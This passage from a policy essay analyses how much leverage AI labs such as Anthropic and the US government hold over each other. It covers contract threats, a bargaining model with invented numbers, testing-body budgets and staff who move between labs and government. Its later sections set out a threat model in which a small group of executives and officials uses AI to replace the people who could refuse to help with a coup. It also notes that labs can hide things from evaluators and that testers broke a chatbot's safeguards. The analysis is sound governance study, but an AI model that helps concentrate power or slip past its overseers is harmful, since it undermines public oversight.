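Threats to the rest of the business are much stronger. If refusing the Pentagon put half of the $14 billion at risk, the possible loss would be $7 billion, or 35 times the contract. A lab that cared only about revenue would worry more about the threat than about the contract if it thought the chance of that loss was above about 3% (200 ÷ 7,000). The threat can also work without a formal order. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that the dispute might lead customers to delay or forgo purchases however the lawsuits end. It also said that its stance on AI safety might bring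 "disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*.

Officials could put pressure on a lab even faster by controlling its releases. Anthropic took in about $183 million a day in the third quarter, so an order to shut down all its models would cost it the value of the whole Pentagon contract in about 26 hours.

Anthropic may be most vulnerable to government pressure through its supply of chips. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years. It will also pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the promised capacity is ready, which it expected in December. SpaceXAI belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX, which makes the rival Grok models and has large contracts with the Pentagon. Officials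 who wanted to hurt Anthropic could put pressure on this supplier, which already competes with it. According to thezvi, Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, enough to survive the loss of any number of Pentagon contracts. That money would not help if suppliers refused to sell to Anthropic.

Carrying out these threats harms the state too. The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, also affected allied governments. A lab will believe a threat only if it thinks officials would rather carry it out than back down, which becomes less likely as government agencies rely more on the lab's model.

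### How substitute labs change the balance

A simple version of the mathematician John Nash's bargaining model shows why rival labs matter. Each side gets its fallback, meaning what it would have without a deal, plus half of whatever the deal adds. Suppose supplying the state with a lab's best model creates 100 units of value, which the two sides divide through price and through concessions on how the state may use it. If the state's fallback is *s* and the lab's is *l*, the lab gets

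*l* + (100 − *s* − *l*) / 2 = (100 + *l* − *s*) / 2

and the state gets the rest. The state's fallback depends on other labs. Suppose a rival's model would be worth 90 to the state, and each rival has a 50% chance of accepting the terms that this lab refuses. With *n* rivals, the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.5ⁿ, so the state's fallback is 90 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ). The table shows the lab's share when refusing costs it nothing (*l* = 0) and when the state can impose a penalty of 40 (*l* = −40). All these numbers are invented.

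| Rival labs | State's fallback | Lab's share, no penalty | Lab's share, penalty of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 30 |
| 1 | 45 | 27.5 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 67.5 | 16.3 | −3.8 |
| 3 | 78.8 | 10.6 | −9.4 |

A negative share means the lab accepts a deal that leaves it worse off than if the state had never approached it, because refusing would be even worse. The lab loses 22.5 units when the first rival is added and fewer than six when the third is, so the state gains much more from having a second supplier than from a fourth.

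Anthropic was near the bottom of the table in February 2026, because OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon on the night of the deadline. But rivals help the state only if they will accept its terms. If each of the three rivals had only a 10% chance of accepting, the lab's share without a penalty would rise from 10.6 to about 38. Labs that all kept the same limits on military use would therefore be in a much stronger position, even without a formal agreement.

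The model also implies that merging the labs into a single national project would give its managers the strongest position in the table, because the state would have no rival supplier. General Groves, by contrast, could replace DuPont with General Electric at Hanford. After a complete merger, the state could still dismiss individual managers, but it would need other people who understood the work to replace them.

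If the state holds the weights, it can fall back on its own copy of the model. If that copy were worth 90 on the first day, the lab's share would fall to 5. But if the copy lost half its value every six months as newer models appeared, it would be worth 22.5 after a year, and the lab's share would rise back to about 39. Fast progress therefore favours whoever can build the next model. That would change if the copy were good enough at AI research to improve itself, because the state could then keep up without the lab's staff.

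### What officials can check for themselves

Officials have a harder time bargaining with a lab when they don't know what it is offering. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, describes a large gap in knowledge between the labs and the government, partly because the labs keep much of what they know secret from competitors. Officials who cannot assess a model have to rely on its maker to tell them what it can do. Government agencies also have uneven access to the models. IFP found that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American power grids and hospitals, still did not have access to the Mythos model weeks after its release.

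CAISI, the main American testing body, is tiny. It recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, gives its budget as $10 million a year. IFP puts it at $15 million for the 2026 financial year, including part of a temporary loan, and estimates that the centre needs $84 million to do everything the administration has asked of it. A technical employee costs about $350,000 in total by IFP's estimate, so $15 million would pay for about 43 of them and leave nothing for compute.

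The administration's budget request for the 2027 financial year would raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by two officials of the centre's parent agency. In January the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop.

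Britain spends about eight times as much. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) has £360 million of government backing and roughly 100 employees, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Star. The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, and others working on policy and operations.

| Organisation | Money | Staff |
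|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (United States) | $10 million a year, or $15 million with the loan | Enough money for about 43 technical staff |
| AISI (Britain) | About $80 million a year, from the Associated Press's comparison | Roughly 100, or more than 100 technical staff by its own count |
| Anthropic | $16.8 billion of revenue in one quarter | Thousands |

A lab spends most of its revenue on things other than testing, so the last row exaggerates the gap. But one month of Anthropic's payments to SpaceXAI would fund CAISSI for about 300 years.

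A small team can still find out a lot. British testers broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, and the institute published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. A lab that exaggerated its safeguards would risk being caught. But the testers could more easily miss something the lab wanted to hide, because the companies do not tell them how they train their best models, and the institute has no legal power to require it.

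The US government's AI testers have become less independent. CAISI's director lost the job days after starting in April, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the centre has stopped publishing its research. In June Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, asked the White House to let it publish again. He noted that Trump's order had given the classified tests of cyber capabilities to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cites The Information. One White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Some people outside government think the closer ties could bring the centre more money, while critics told the Associated Press that officials might soften its findings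 to please the industry.

The centre's budget understates what the government knows about hacking, because the NSA employs many experts. The budget is a better guide to what the government knows about fields such as automated AI research, where the intelligence agencies have no similar tradition. Secret testing also helps only the officials who can see the results. It could inform the president, through the NSA and a few White House staff, without informing Congress or anyone else who is supposed to check him.

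### People who move between labs and government

Governments can close some of this gap by hiring from the labs. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team and also advises the British prime minister. Between them, its chief scientist and research director have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Its interim director came from the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Some staff describe the job as a "tour of duty". Those below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down pay packages worth millions of dollars.

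The United States has recruited less successfully. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute told Axios that fewer than 1% of people with doctorates in AI go into government. But some influential people have moved between government and the AI industry. A former NSA director sits on OpenAI's board, and Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, was previously a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI and xAI.

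Hiring from an industry can also lead to capture. An official might go easy on a lab because he hopes to work there or still owns its shares. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, sold his early stake in Anthropic after joining the institute, when the company was worth a tiny fraction of what it is now. Selling shares is a good remedy for financial conflicts, but it doesn't address beliefs that an official shares with a lab. Someone who spent five years at a lab may sincerely think its way of measuring danger is the only sensible one.

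AISI's testers have found major safety gaps in every leading model they examined, which is some evidence against the simplest version of this worry, that former lab staff will go easy on the labs. They may even be harder to fool, since they know which claims to doubt. But the institute keeps much of its research private, so outsiders can't tell how it treats the labs on questions that never become public.

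Embedded staff also carry knowledge, and it matters whether they go from a lab into an agency or from outside into a lab. The Anthropic engineers inside the NSA can teach officials to use Mythos, but they also learn how the agency works, and the company could withdraw them after a dispute. Evaluators placed inside a lab would give outsiders knowledge they could keep. thezvi reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company will accept such evaluators without waiting for other labs, but wants the whole industry to agree before it slows development.

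The Super Intelligence Force has considered both government checks and industry self-regulation. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports Kupor saying that the government would not "sit around and wait for the companies" to say they had done their work. He suggested that outside auditors report to the companies' boards, with officials still able to verify the results. But Daws (2026) writes in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the Force's head, Jay Clayton, may also let industry leaders set up their own body for safety and security standards. If he does, officials without enough experts would be judging the labs by rules the labs had written.

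### The case for officials

If a state's armed forces depend on a lab's models, its officials will probably want the override rights that The Cairo Review predicts, but that dependence also makes those rights harder to get. In the bargaining model, an indispensable lab gets the largest share, and the state can reduce that share only with threats it is willing to carry out.

Officials might instead take control of the company itself. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, argues that the government might be able to take over Anthropic for much less than $1.4 trillion, the valuation at which the company then hoped to list.

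Anthropic's share structure would make it hard for a government to gain control by buying shares. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single share held by a company of its seven founders carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects and removes a majority of the directors through its own class of shares. A government that spent more than a trillion dollars on every other share that votes on those matters would have at most 49.9% of the votes and could not choose most of the board.

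The government might seize only the founders' share and the trust's shares, arguing that they have little market value because they confer no right to profits. The founders would reply that control of one of the world's most valuable companies is worth a great deal. No court has priced shares like these, and a president would still need a law authorising the seizure. Even a successful seizure would give officials control of the board but would not secure the staff's cooperation.

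### The case for lab leaders

Lab leaders have an advantage over officials because they stay in their jobs longer. thezvi expects Anthropic's founders to run the company more or less indefinitely through their special share, while CAISSI had two directors in 2026 and lost both. An official new to the field will probably defer, at least at first, to people who have built several generations of models.

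The best published support for the view that lab leaders would control a merged project is IFP's account of how much less officials know than the labs, together with critics' fear that political appointees will tone down test results to please the industry. This gap in knowledge is less serious when there are several labs, because officials can ask one company to check another's claims, which they couldn't do with a single merged project. Amazon's warning about Fable 5 was an informal example of such a check, though it also showed that the company giving a second opinion may have its own commercial interests.

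This outcome also depends on the lab's leaders understanding their own systems. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors it could lose visibility into its own operations as it relies more on Claude. If AI systems did most of the research, the executives might depend on the models' reports much as officials depend on the executives.

### The case for a small joint group

The main argument for the third outcome is Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's warning that AI could replace the people who might refuse to help with a coup. The group would also have reason to include both executives, who can run the models, and officials, who have legal authority and troops, because each side lacks what the other has. They could gain more by working with each other than by staying loyal to their institutions.

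The members of such a group would also need one another, which would hold the group together and limit what any one of them could do. An executive could lock the officials out of the models, and an official could have the executive arrested. If one member learned to run everything alone, that member would no longer need the others.

There is no real case of this in AI, but the informal talks over Fable 5 show that a handful of people can settle who may use a frontier model. Those people answered to a president and a board that could overrule them, and journalists soon learned who had taken part. Classifying a project would make such press scrutiny much weaker.

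### Conditions that favour each outcome

| Condition | Officials direct the lab | The lab directs officials | A joint group escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custody of weights | The government has a current copy and can run it | Only the lab has one | A few people from both sides control all the copies |
| Number of suppliers | Several, with at least one willing to accept the state's terms | One, or several that refuse the same things | One secret project |
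| In-house expertise | Government staff can test, run and retrain models | Officials rely on the lab's staff | Only a few cleared people understand the system, or AI does most of the work |
| Pace of progress | Slow enough for a copy to stay useful and for officials to learn | Fast, so that the lab's next model soon matters more | So fast that boards and legislators cannot follow decisions |

In late 2026 the number of suppliers favoured officials, while the pace of progress and the shortage of government experts favoured the labs. Custody partly favoured both, because Anthropic says it cannot interfere with a model it has delivered to the Pentagon, but only Anthropic can train the next one. Of these four factors, expertise would be the cheapest for the government to change. IFP's $84 million, about the price of one F-35 fighter jet, would pay only for evaluators. The government would need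 far more to run a lab without its managers.
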